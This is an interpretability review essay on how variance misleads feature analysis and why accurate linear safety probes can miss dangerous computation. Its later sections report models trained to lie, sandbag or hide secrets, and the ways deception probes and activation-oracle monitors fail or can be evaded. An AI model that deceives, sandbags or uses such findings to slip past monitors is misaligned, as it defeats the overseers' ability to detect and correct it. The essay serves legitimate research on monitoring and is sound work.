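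Some direct evidence suggests that later layers treat SAE-built vectors differently from real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, mentioned earlier, found that its artificial activations lacked plateaus even when the latents were chosen with realistic statistics, which made the activations behave more like real ones in other respects. This result is only suggestive, because the artificial activations were new combinations of latents rather than reconstructions of real activations.

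Researchers on the Gemma project expected that deleting the errors would create less natural inputs than replacing the errors with their averages. Deletion did more damage than averaging when they removed errors from a few layers at a time, but it did less in the repair experiment. There, after deleting the errors, they could bring faithfulness back to 1 by restoring 100 latents per layer in layers 16 to 19.

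They also trained linear probes on the errors to test whether named properties could be read from them. The first probes did better on the error than on the full activation. When they switched to logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, accuracy rose everywhere and probes on the full activation did better than those on the error. Poor training settings probably caused the early result. Steering along the error probe's direction for truth was also less effective than steering with a probe trained elsewhere.

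In a discussion of the Gemma results, another researcher suggested restoring the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. If restoring the nonlinear part alone repaired the model's performance, that would probably be because it makes the input look normal again. If restoring the linear part did, the error would more likely contain features that the model uses. Engels and colleagues had measured how each part affects the loss on ordinary text, but that doesn't show which part a particular circuit needs.

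The result would still be ambiguous, because an unlearned feature can end up in the nonlinear part, as the pair of superposed features showed. A stronger test would restore each part using errors from other prompts, some with the same verb form and some with the opposite one. If both kinds repaired the damage equally well, later layers would need only a realistic input. If only errors from prompts with the same verb form worked, that part would carry information about the subject's number. The researchers would first have to remove the component of the error along the directions of the active latents, because otherwise this information could come from a feature the SAE had learned but reconstructed too weakly.

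## Low-variance components that drive behaviour

Researchers often use variance as a guide to importance. PCA ranks directions by variance, and an SAE's training objective penalises the squared length of the reconstruction error. By that standard, a component that accounts for 5% of the activation's variance is minor.

The hundred-coordinate example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the next layer computes the sum w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀. If x₁ becomes ten times smaller and w₁ ten times larger, the sum stays the same, but x₁'s share of the activation's variance falls from 1% to 0.01%. Because the coordinates are independent, xᵢ contributes

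wᵢ² Var(xᵢ)

to the variance of the sum. This depends on how strongly the next layer responds to xᵢ as well as on how much xᵢ varies.

Training probably limits the mismatch between a component's variance and its effect on behaviour. Reading a tiny signal requires large weights, which many training methods penalise, and interference from other features can obscure the signal. Only experiments can show how large the mismatch is in practice.

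### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two features of the same 32-bit input. The easy feature was the value of one bit. The hard feature was the parity of four other bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Each feature had its own output, and the trained networks got both right on every held-out input.

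The output layer obtains both features in the same way, by applying a linear map to the last hidden layer. Yet in *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that the easy feature explained over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard feature about 5%. They measured this with the reverse R² from the first section, using one label at a time. Variance grows with the square of distance, so the average activations for the two values of the easy feature were about √10, or 3.2, times as far apart as those for the hard feature.

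The output layer is itself a pair of perfect linear probes. Someone who found only the probe for the easy feature would get a perfect score, but that probe doesn't read the part of the activation that determines the network's other output.

PCA would not have helped much. In a plot of the first two principal components, the activations formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature made no visible difference. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one. Performance on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. Training on more easy features pushed the hard feature into later components.

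To check that the network used both features, they steered each activation along the difference between the average activations for a feature's two values. This could flip the network's answer for that feature on every input without changing its answer for the other, except when the change along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller change than flipping the other, so the hard feature's low variance made the output easier to disturb along that direction.

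### Two causes of the difference

One cause of the gap is the order of learning. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once, but the variance it explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while they were learning the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

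The other cause is that a network can compute the same nonlinear feature in several ways that produce different activations. The simplest case is XOR, the parity of two bits X and Y. A network can compute it with one hidden unit for OR and another for NAND (not both), or with one for "X but not Y" and another for "Y but not X".

| X, Y | XOR | OR, NAND | X but not Y, Y but not X |
|---|---|---|---|
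| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

An output layer can compute XOR by adding the two units in either pair and, for the first pair, subtracting 1. No function converts either pair into the other, because only the first has the same values for inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), and only the second has the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). In both pairs, XOR explains only a third of the units' variance. The rest comes from the difference between the two units, which the output layer doesn't use, although the computation depends on both units. By contrast, if two units both copy a linear feature X, then X explains all of their variance.

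To measure this second cause, Lampinen and colleagues replaced the hard feature's single label with a separate label for every pattern of its input bits. Four bits have 16 patterns, and any function of the four bits is a linear function of those 16 labels. In the XOR example, the corresponding four labels would explain 100% of the variance for both pairs of units. They ran this analysis on a range of hard features:

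| Training | Variance explained by the hard feature's label | Variance explained by all patterns of its inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Far below the easy feature | Still well below it |
| Hard feature first | Closer, but still below | Level with the easy feature, or slightly above |

The two causes together account for the gap, but neither does alone. However, the analysis favours the hard feature because it counts every function of those bits, including ones the network never uses.

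Rare features also explained less variance than common ones. The researchers attributed this to learning, since a rare feature effectively gets fewer training updates, but part of the difference follows from how variance is calculated. If the activations for a feature's two values are a distance Δ apart and the feature is present in a fraction q of inputs, it contributes q(1 − q)Δ² to the variance. That is 0.25Δ² for a feature present half the time and 0.09Δ² for one present 10% of the time, even if the network represents both equally clearly.

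Simple features did not always dominate. Networks trained with the optimiser Adam and moderate rates of dropout (randomly switching off units) slightly favoured the hard feature. ResNet image networks gave shape more variance than colour in pictures of single objects, although they learned colour faster. So a researcher can't assume that the missing features are always the complicated ones.

### Computing on encrypted data

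A linear probe could at least read the hard feature in the last hidden layer of those networks. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that a computation doesn't require its features to be linearly readable. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces a new encrypted value, which decrypts to the result the same step would have given on the original data.

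A toy version works with single bits. Write a ⊕ b for the XOR of a and b. To encrypt the two bits, draw random bits k and m as keys, and store a ⊕ k and b ⊕ m. Then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ m) = (a ⊕ b) ⊕ (k ⊕ m),

so combining the stored bits gives a ⊕ b, encrypted with the key k ⊕ m. Without the keys, the stored bits reveal nothing about a or b. If an activation contains both a ⊕ k and k, it determines a completely, but a linear probe for a has an R² of 0, because a is uncorrelated with each of them. A small nonlinear probe would recover it. Full homomorphic encryption supports arbitrary calculations, not only XOR, and its designers intend it to defeat nonlinear decoders too.

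Homomorphic encryption shows that a system can compute systematically with information that no practical probe can read, but it doesn't show that trained networks do so. Lampinen and colleagues point out that it is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that such computational overhead may help push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats. A language model's output layer also needs a linearly readable answer, so only intermediate steps could stay hidden from a probe.

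The example is really about readability rather than variance. Encrypted values could take up most of an activation's variance and look exactly like noise.

### Swapping a small part of a concept

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, provide evidence from large language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose directions by their effect on the output instead of their variance, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it averages the derivatives of the final activations with respect to the activation at that layer:

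J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards. Multiplying J by the matrix of the output layer gives one direction, called a lens vector, for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation slightly along a token's lens vector raises that token's score, on average, at the current position and later ones.

They also computed a vector for each concept by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a lens component and a remainder. The lens component was the best approximation they could find by adding positive multiples of 16 lens vectors. It accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, and the remainder accounted for the rest.

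In the main test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its chosen item for another, such as soccer for rugby, using one part of the concept vectors at a time. They picked new items that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers.

| What they swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | New item among the five most likely answers |
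|---|---|---|
| Lens component | 6–7% | 59% of trials |
| Remainder | About 93% | 5% of trials |
| The two items' own lens vectors | Not applicable | 88% of trials |

The contrast between the lens component and the remainder is striking, but the design exaggerates it because the researchers scaled all changes to the same length. The lens component, with 6–7% of the variance, is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so they enlarged it nearly four times as much. The test shows that the lens component has more effect per unit of length, but not how often a swap at its natural size would have worked. In a related test, however, the remainder produced few reports of the concept even at several times the strength, so scaling alone does not explain its weakness.

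Second, the result is partly circular, because the lens selects directions that make the model more likely to say a word, and the test measures whether the model says the word. Another experiment is less circular, because it concerns a concept that the model needs but doesn't say. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. For 90 prompts of this type, Gurnee and colleagues estimated a direction for the unspoken concept from the model's activations on other prompts that implied it. Here the lens component had 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the model's top answer to the one matching the new concept in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%.

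The remainder therefore has some effect, and it may be the part that matters for some tasks. When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the lens vector for Spanish with the one for French, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The information it used to do so must lie outside those two lens vectors. So a component can control one behaviour and be irrelevant to another, even when both depend on the same fact.

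Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain why the lens can select directions with so little variance. For a direction v of length one, they write the size of the average response as a product:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

Here a(v) is the average size of the response in the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. One is high if the response stays similar across later positions, as a document's topic might, and the other if it is similar in different contexts. None of the factors involves the variance of the activation along v, so a direction that the lens selects may explain any share of the activation's variance, small or large.

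Shi and colleagues caution that the swap results come from proprietary models and that they found no replication. Neel Nanda has since replicated some of the study's findings on an open-weight model, in a collection of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Shi and colleagues also note that the study didn't test whether SAEs lose the lens component.

### A high-variance direction that hardly matters

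Conversely, a high-variance component can have little effect on behaviour. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) took GPT-2 small's activations just before layer 10 and replaced each one's value along the first principal component with the value from a different text, at every position except the first. This barely changed the model's predictions, with a KL divergence of 0.01. Doing the same to any of the next 29 components had a larger effect.

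An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct this direction anyway to reach a low error. Braun and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE with one trained to preserve the model's output and later activations. They plotted the latents of both on a two-dimensional map that places similar directions close together. One region contained 593 latents from the ordinary SAE and only 2 from the other, and these latents all pointed away from the first principal component. The 593 latents made up a little under 2% of the roughly 33,000 that the ordinary SAE had in use.

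The exception for the first position matters because the principal component points almost exactly towards the huge activations that GPT-2 produces there. At layer 6, for example, these activations have a length of about 3,000. In a text of 1,024 tokens, a quantity that is 3,000 at the first position and zero everywhere else has a variance of about 8,800, the same as one that varies at every position with a standard deviation of 94. A direction can therefore have the highest variance because of a single position per text. The experiment shows that the direction's value is nearly irrelevant at the other 1,023 positions, but it does not show that the model ignores its largest source of variance altogether. The second SAE reflected this, reproducing the direction almost perfectly at the first position and poorly elsewhere.

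### Noise and the case for variance

Lampinen and colleagues warn that ignoring variance would introduce another large bias, since many components of an activation are noise. Their small network has only two outputs, so at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer can affect them, however wide the layer is. Someone who gave every direction in that layer equal weight would spend nearly all of their time on irrelevant ones. The worry about noise also applies to language models, but this limit doesn't, because they compute scores for tens of thousands of tokens.

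A direction's variance is also some guide to its effect. Ostrow and colleagues measured how strongly the later layers of four open-weight language models respond to different directions. The responses to principal components were surprisingly large compared with those to random directions. In Qwen3-14B, they matched the responses to the lens's directions after the first five. High-variance directions are therefore a sensible place to start, despite exceptions such as the one in GPT-2.

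A feature's variance can also influence what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of a finished network, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features predicted the labels well, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one.

### When one cause masks another

Interventions can show that a component affects behaviour, but researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose what to intervene on. Any bias in those methods affects which components get tested, so a series of successful interventions doesn't rule out missed components. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, could test the direction for the hour only because they had looked outside the weekday ring.

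A strong intervention can also hide a second mechanism, a problem that Lampinen and colleagues call causal preemption. Suppose a network stores an answer y, which is 1 or −1, in two coordinates, x₁ = x₂ = y, and outputs the sign of x₁ + x₂. When y is 1:

| Change | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Set x₁ to −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Set x₁ to its average, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set x₁ to −1, its natural value for the other answer | 0 | Undecided |
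| Set both to 0 | 0 | Undecided |

Someone who tried only the strong change would conclude that x₁ controls the output, and someone who tried only ablation would conclude that the network doesn't need it. Neither test would show that the second coordinate is just as important. Changing each coordinate by a natural amount, and then both together, would show this.

The same problem affects a control in the lens study. To test whether the remainder's 28% success rate on unspoken concepts depended on the lens component, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap while holding that component at its original value throughout the later layers. The rate fell to 6%. They conclude that the remainder works mainly by changing the lens component in later layers. This may be right, but holding the component at its original value also keeps the original concept in place, where it competes with the new one.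 In the toy network, holding x₁ at 1 while setting x₂ to −1 would also fail to flip the output, even though x₂ acts on the output directly. Setting the lens component to an average that favours neither concept would be a fairer test.

### Searching by effect

A search guided by effect would rank directions by how much the output changes when the activation moves along them by a realistic amount. Let g be the gradient of some output score with respect to the activation, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The directions to look for are the leading eigenvectors of

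Σ^½ E[ggᵀ] Σ^½,

converted back from whitened coordinates. For the sum in the opening example, the i-th diagonal entry of this matrix is wᵢ² Var(xᵢ). A direction scores highly only if it both varies and matters.

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) built a similar method that uses each layer's effect on the next instead of a single output score. They whiten the activations, compute the gradients on many inputs, and rotate the activations to line up with the directions that have the most effect. In small networks for modular addition and image classification, the method was better than PCA at isolating the directions that the networks used. In GPT-2 small and an even smaller language model, the directions it found were no easier to interpret than principal components. Superposition may be the reason, because the method assumes that a layer has no more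 features than dimensions.

SAEs can avoid that assumption. The output-preserving SAE of Braun and colleagues needed about 37 active latents per token at layer 6, compared with 69 for an ordinary SAE that did slightly more damage to the model's predictions. It took two to three and a half times as long to train. Preserving only the final output was not enough, because SAEs trained that way learned quite different dictionaries from different random starts, and the later layers reached similar predictions through different activations.

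Gradients have blind spots of their own. If moving along a direction raises a score in half of all contexts and lowers it in the other half, the average derivative is zero and the Jacobian lens misses the direction. The matrix above squares the gradients before averaging, so it doesn't have this problem. But on an activation plateau, all gradients are small, even if a larger step would change the output completely. Gradients are therefore better for suggesting directions than for ruling them out. A full search might go as follows:

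1. List as many of the network's behaviours as possible, and choose a score for each.
2. Use gradients to propose directions, including some with little variance.
3. Test each direction by replacing its value with the value from another input, which keeps the size of the change natural. Compare the effect with that of random directions that have the same variance.
4. Test directions together as well as separately, in case one makes up for another.
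5. Keep everything found so far and replace the whole remainder of the activation with that of another input. If any of the scores changes, something is still missing.

The last step replaces the variance-based stopping rule of explanation via regression. It would have exposed the gap immediately in the network with an easy and a hard feature, because keeping only the first two principal components left accuracy on the hard feature at chance. But this works only if the list in step 1 includes the hard feature's output. Lampinen and colleagues therefore emphasize most the need to describe a system's behaviour completely, which is possible for a network with two outputs but very difficult for a language model.

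## The argument that an accurate safety probe can miss dangerous computation

Developers who worry about a few particular behaviours do not need a complete list of everything a language model does. They can train a linear probe for each one, such as lying or helping with a scam, and watch its output while the model runs. Probes of this kind often score almost perfectly in tests. There is a simple argument against relying on those scores:

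1. A probe's score measures how well it predicts chosen labels on chosen inputs.
2. Even a probe with a high score leaves most of the activation unread.
3. A model's behaviour can depend on the part that the probe does not read.
4. Computation that matters for safety may take place in that part.
5. A high score is therefore weak evidence that no such computation is happening.

The first two premises hold for every single-direction probe, and earlier sections gave clear examples of the third. The fourth is only a possibility. How worrying the conclusion is depends on how often that possibility occurs in real models and how well probe scores carry over from tests to new situations.

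### Scores depend on labels and inputs

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained linear probes for 55 kinds of harmful content, such as employment scams, racial hate and weapons, on the outputs of the attention modules in Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe learned to tell ten harmful prompts from ten ordinary ones. Mean accuracy was 0.90 on test data from the same sources. They combined the 55 probes into one classifier by taking the highest score, and tested it on school maths problems and a new collection of harmful requests. Mean accuracy fell to 0.65. The classifier labelled many harmful requests safe at the first and last layers, so this average understates its accuracy at the middle layers.

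The ordinary prompts came from one data set and the harmful ones from another, so a probe could succeed by learning any difference between the two. The 55 probe directions were nearly parallel in almost every layer, although scams and racial hate have little in common. The probes may share a general direction for harm, or they may point along whatever separates the two data sets. The words that scored highest for weapons in one layer included "the" and "Halifax", which suggests that harm alone does not explain the similarity.

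In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for their deception probe. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too weak to be a robust defence.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, later lowered one of these figures. In *Did you lie?*, they found that the released code did not set the threshold as the paper described. When they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers in a role-playing test, down from 96%. The correction does not change AUROC, so AUROC alone would not have revealed the problem.

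Probe scores drop more on new kinds of deception. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes five probes trained on pairs of conversations with identical answers, where only the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) made one answer honest and the other deceptive. Three had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out pairs, but the best score on two new test sets combined was 0.722. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on the set where the system prompt again determined which answers were deceptive, but none scored above 0.706 on the set where the content of the answer determined this. The probes had probably learned more about the instructions than about lying.

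Another experiment tested deception probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probes averaged 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from their own data set and 0.468 on other data sets. Probes trained on role-play scored only 0.16 to 0.27 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), so they usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive.

### What deception probes learn instead

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what such probes pick up. They had three language models play 15 characters who deny well-known facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. In the first test, true answers followed an ordinary system prompt and false ones followed the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by reading the prompt alone. In the second, both kinds of answer followed the character's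 prompt. A further test used simple questions with a formatting rule, where the false answer obeyed the rule and the true one broke it. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | False answer obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
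| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe, whose training data include instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The scores near zero in the last column show that the three older probes ranked obedient answers as truthful. Obedience and truthfulness go together in ordinary training data because developers train models to be honest, and an honest answer usually follows instructions. The new probe's perfect score in that column is expected because its training data was designed to separate the two. Its score of 0.976 in the middle column is more impressive because the characters there were not in its training data.

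It is debatable whether a model that plays a flat-earther is lying. von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its usual role as an assistant. A probe that labels the character's beliefs as true would do badly by this definition, but it might be right about what the model represents as true in that context.

More data of the same kind would not have separated obedience from truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why with a game in which a model learns a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. On ally trials the true bit t and the prescribed answer a are always equal, so training a probe for one is the same as training it for the other. On rival trials a = 1 − t, and for any fixed probe score

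AUROC for a = 1 − AUROC for t.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it deceived the rival every time. A probe fitted on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. In Llama 3.1 8B, two probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but their perfect scores on cooperative behaviour could not have shown how differently they would perform on the same rival trials, where one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

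The labels used to test a deception probe may also be wrong. On the usual definition, a model lies only if it believes the opposite of what it says, which is hard to check. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models trained to deceive, and for most of them found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. In one public data set, an automated reviewer disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies. Some of a deception probe's apparent errors are therefore probably correct classifications of mislabelled examples.

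Defenders of probes can reply that better training data would fix most of this, and some evidence supports them. According to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes on Gemma 3 models had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean text, but their performance collapsed when the writing style changed. Training on several styles restored the average AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the instructions used in training account for 70% of a probe's performance, and that targeting particular kinds of deception improved accuracy by 20% on average.

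But such repairs work best for changes that the researcher has thought of. When Cooney and colleagues retrained Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on more varied examples, its median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.84 to 0.81. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three tests that von Klinski and colleagues had designed to expose shortcuts, but it scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. The probe must therefore have relied on at least one more shortcut that they had not identified.

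### Reading more of the activation is not a cure

The unread component can contain the property that the probe predicts. Shah and colleagues deleted each harm probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, and the new probe was also highly accurate. This may only mean that deletion left part of the original signal behind, as in the two-dimensional example from the first section. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* offers better evidence that one direction is not enough. Single directions reached AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal.

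A safety monitor that can use more of the information in the activation can still fail on new kinds of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models, which can use any nonlinear function of their activations, to say whether they had just lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, and combining more data sets did not help. A detector for one kind of claimed inability worked on another, but detectors for factual lies did not work on role-play. The researchers conclude that their detectors had learned surface features of each setting.

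Using less of the activation can even improve a probe. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that probes in Llama 3.1 8B restricted to a few well-chosen principal components work almost as well on new deception data sets as probes trained on those data sets. The restricted probes used less of the activation than ordinary ones, but some of what they left out would have caused errors. The share of the activation that a probe leaves out is therefore a poor measure of how much dangerous computation it will miss.

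### Detecting, steering and removing

The Jacobian-lens swaps and the network with an easy and a hard feature both showed that behaviour can depend on components that a probe doesn't read. For safety probes, the most relevant evidence comes from removing the directions they read. Steering is a weaker test, because a large enough push along a direction can change behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

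In 2026 an independent researcher compared detection, steering and removal for two behaviours: refusing requests, and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The researcher found each direction in two ways, once as the difference between the average activations of the two classes and once as the weights of a logistic regression. Nearly all the directions detected the behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and all of them could steer it. Removing them had mixed results:

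| Model and behaviour | Difference between averages | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Behaviour fell | Behaviour fell |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Behaviour rose by 3 percentage points | Behaviour fell |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Behaviour fell | No clear effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | No reduction (this direction also failed at detection) | Failed at three of four stages of training |

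The researcher attributes the result to covariance, meaning how activations vary within each class. If refused prompts also tend to be more formal, the difference between the class averages mixes refusal with formality. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the first of which drives refusal while the second only follows formality, and the averages are (0, 0) for accepted prompts and (1, 3) for refused ones. Removing the direction (1, 3) from an informal prompt at (1, 0) leaves (0.9, −0.3), so 90% of the refusal signal survives. In Gemma 2, correcting for variation within the classes turned the 3-point rise into a 17-point fall.

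This explanation has limits. With the same numbers, a formal prompt at (1, 3) ends up at (0, 0), with no refusal signal left, so removal should fail mainly on prompts that differ from the ones used to find the direction. The explanation also doesn't cover sycophancy in Llama 3, where the correction changed nothing, yet removing the logistic regression direction still had no clear effect. That failure may have the simpler cause discussed earlier, that deleting a probe's weights doesn't necessarily delete the property it reads.

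As with any ablation, if removing a direction leaves the behaviour unchanged, that does not prove the model ignores the direction. The four combinations of model and behaviour show that good detection and successful steering do not guarantee that a model relies on a direction, but they are too few to show how often removal has no effect.

Shah and colleagues found a similar contrast. Steering against the main harm direction almost eliminated harmful responses to 100 requests, but removing all 55 directions raised the number of safe responses only from 89 to 91. They suggest that the removal missed further dimensions of harm. However, there was little room for improvement, and they removed the directions at only five layers, so other layers may have compensated.

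### Syntax probes and grammatical performance

If a probe reads information that a model relies on, models with higher probe scores should perform better. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this for grammar in 32 language models. They trained three kinds of linear probe to reconstruct which words in a sentence depend on which. They also measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", than to an incorrect version, such as the same sentence ending in "donates".

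None of the three probes significantly predicted overall performance. In their preprint, Agarwal and colleagues report an adjusted R² of 0.05 for the best-known one. Among 13 areas of grammar, only agreement between pronouns and the words they refer to showed a significant relationship. Even that result may be a coincidence, because a control probe that read word meaning instead of syntax could produce a similar fit. For some of the hardest sentence types, the researchers also checked whether the probe had found the one link that mattered, such as the link between subject and verb. Whether the probe found that link matched whether the model chose the right sentence only 40% to 60% of the time.

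One interpretation is that the models rely on grammatical information that these probes do not detect. But the probes are designed to find a particular kind of diagram that linguists draw, which a model might not need to choose the right verb. The models' overall accuracies also ranged only from roughly 0.78 to 0.86, which makes any correlation hard to detect with 32 models. The study is good evidence against using a probe score as a substitute for testing behaviour, but weaker evidence about where the models store their grammar.

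### Possible and observed hidden computation

A probe could miss dangerous computation if a network stored a plan in a form that no linear model can read, as in the example of encrypted bits, or along a direction for which nobody has labels. We can't infer from these possibilities how often trained models do either.

The closest tests use models trained to hide something. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models from two versions of Qwen. One kind gave wrong answers to maths questions, but only in English. Another assumed that the user was a woman, or a man, and denied having any idea of the user's gender. The models mentioned these secrets in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, but denied them in the answer, which gave the researchers some evidence that the models were really lying.

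| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, models told to lie | Median balanced accuracy, models trained to hide a behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so they ranked answers better than they separated them with a threshold set on ordinary chat. The two seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues instructed an untrained model to keep the user's gender secret, the first probe was again at chance, while the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. The training therefore seems to have caused the second probe's drop.

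Another model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82. The researchers had kept only examples where the secret appeared in the reasoning, which gave this model an advantage. Even so, the result shows that the models had produced evidence of their secrets that both probes largely missed.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) describe a failure in the monitor itself. Their monitor was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They trained copies of Qwen3 8B to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then trained oracles to read these copies. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, while an oracle trained on a copy with that same secret did so only 35% of the time. Linear probes could still identify the word inside the second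 oracle, so a monitor can contain the information it needs without reporting it.

Jayabahu's reward-trained model also kept a readable copy of the truth while it deceived. But the prompt stated the secret bit, so the better probe may only have read a copy of the input. In all of these experiments, researchers introduced the hidden information or behaviour themselves. None of them found a model that had developed a harmful computation during ordinary training that an accurate probe missed.

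That gap in the evidence is hard to close because researchers must establish what the model believes before they can label an example as a lie, which is already a kind of lie detection. Test sets can therefore include only lies that some method can uncover, and a probe's score on them may overstate how well it detects other lies.

### What a quiet probe tells us

The conclusion of the argument is about evidence, so we can put numbers on it. Suppose a probe catches a share c of deceptive answers and falsely flags a share f of honest ones. If it stays quiet, the odds that an answer is deceptive change by a factor of

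(1 − c) / (1 − f).

Suppose 10% of answers are deceptive and the probe falsely flags 1% of honest ones:

| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance of deception after a quiet probe |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | Role-playing test, before the correction | 0.4% |
| 73.2% | The same test, after the correction | 2.9% |
| 5% | What a balanced accuracy of 0.52 implies if f is 1% | 9.6% |

A negative probe result is strong evidence of honesty in the first row but almost worthless in the last. The formula does not include how much of the activation the probe leaves unread. That amount matters only as a reason to suspect that the catch rate could be low for a new kind of deception. So the argument is too strong if it is meant to cover every high score. A high score on cases that closely resemble the dangerous ones is good evidence, but the tests with new data show that this resemblance is easy to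 overestimate.

A probe also provides no assurance about behaviour its label doesn't cover. As Hopkins and colleagues point out, a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false. A lie probe may flag answers that deceive in this way no more often than it flags honest ones. If so, the absence of a flag multiplies the odds of deception by 1, which leaves them unchanged.

### The case for relying on probes

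Advocates of probes can accept most of this and reply that a monitor only needs to detect something that reliably accompanies the dangerous computation, not the computation itself. The sleeper-agent probe in the first section shows how well this can work. Cooney and colleagues call a modest version of this view the "weak hope" that lie detectors can be useful as one tool among several, even if they detect general misbehaviour. They think the "strong hope" of making confident claims about what a model believes is far out of reach.

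A model that deceives repeatedly also gives a monitor many chances to catch it. A probe that catches only 5% of lies would have a 95% chance of catching at least one in 60, if its misses are independent. But a probe that misses one lie will probably miss similar ones. False alarms also add up. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 60 honest answers would trigger at least one alarm about 45% of the time.

A probe that detects a correlate of dangerous computation can also miss the danger if the correlation doesn't hold in the dangerous cases. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested classifiers that detect sandbagging from a model's text, not its activations. The classifiers caught 89% of cases when the test mixed several models, but only 2% when honest and deceptive texts came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise which model wrote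 the text. *Avoiding AI Deception* describes another risk, that optimising a model against a probe can make the probe less reliable because the model may learn to evade detection instead of becoming honest.

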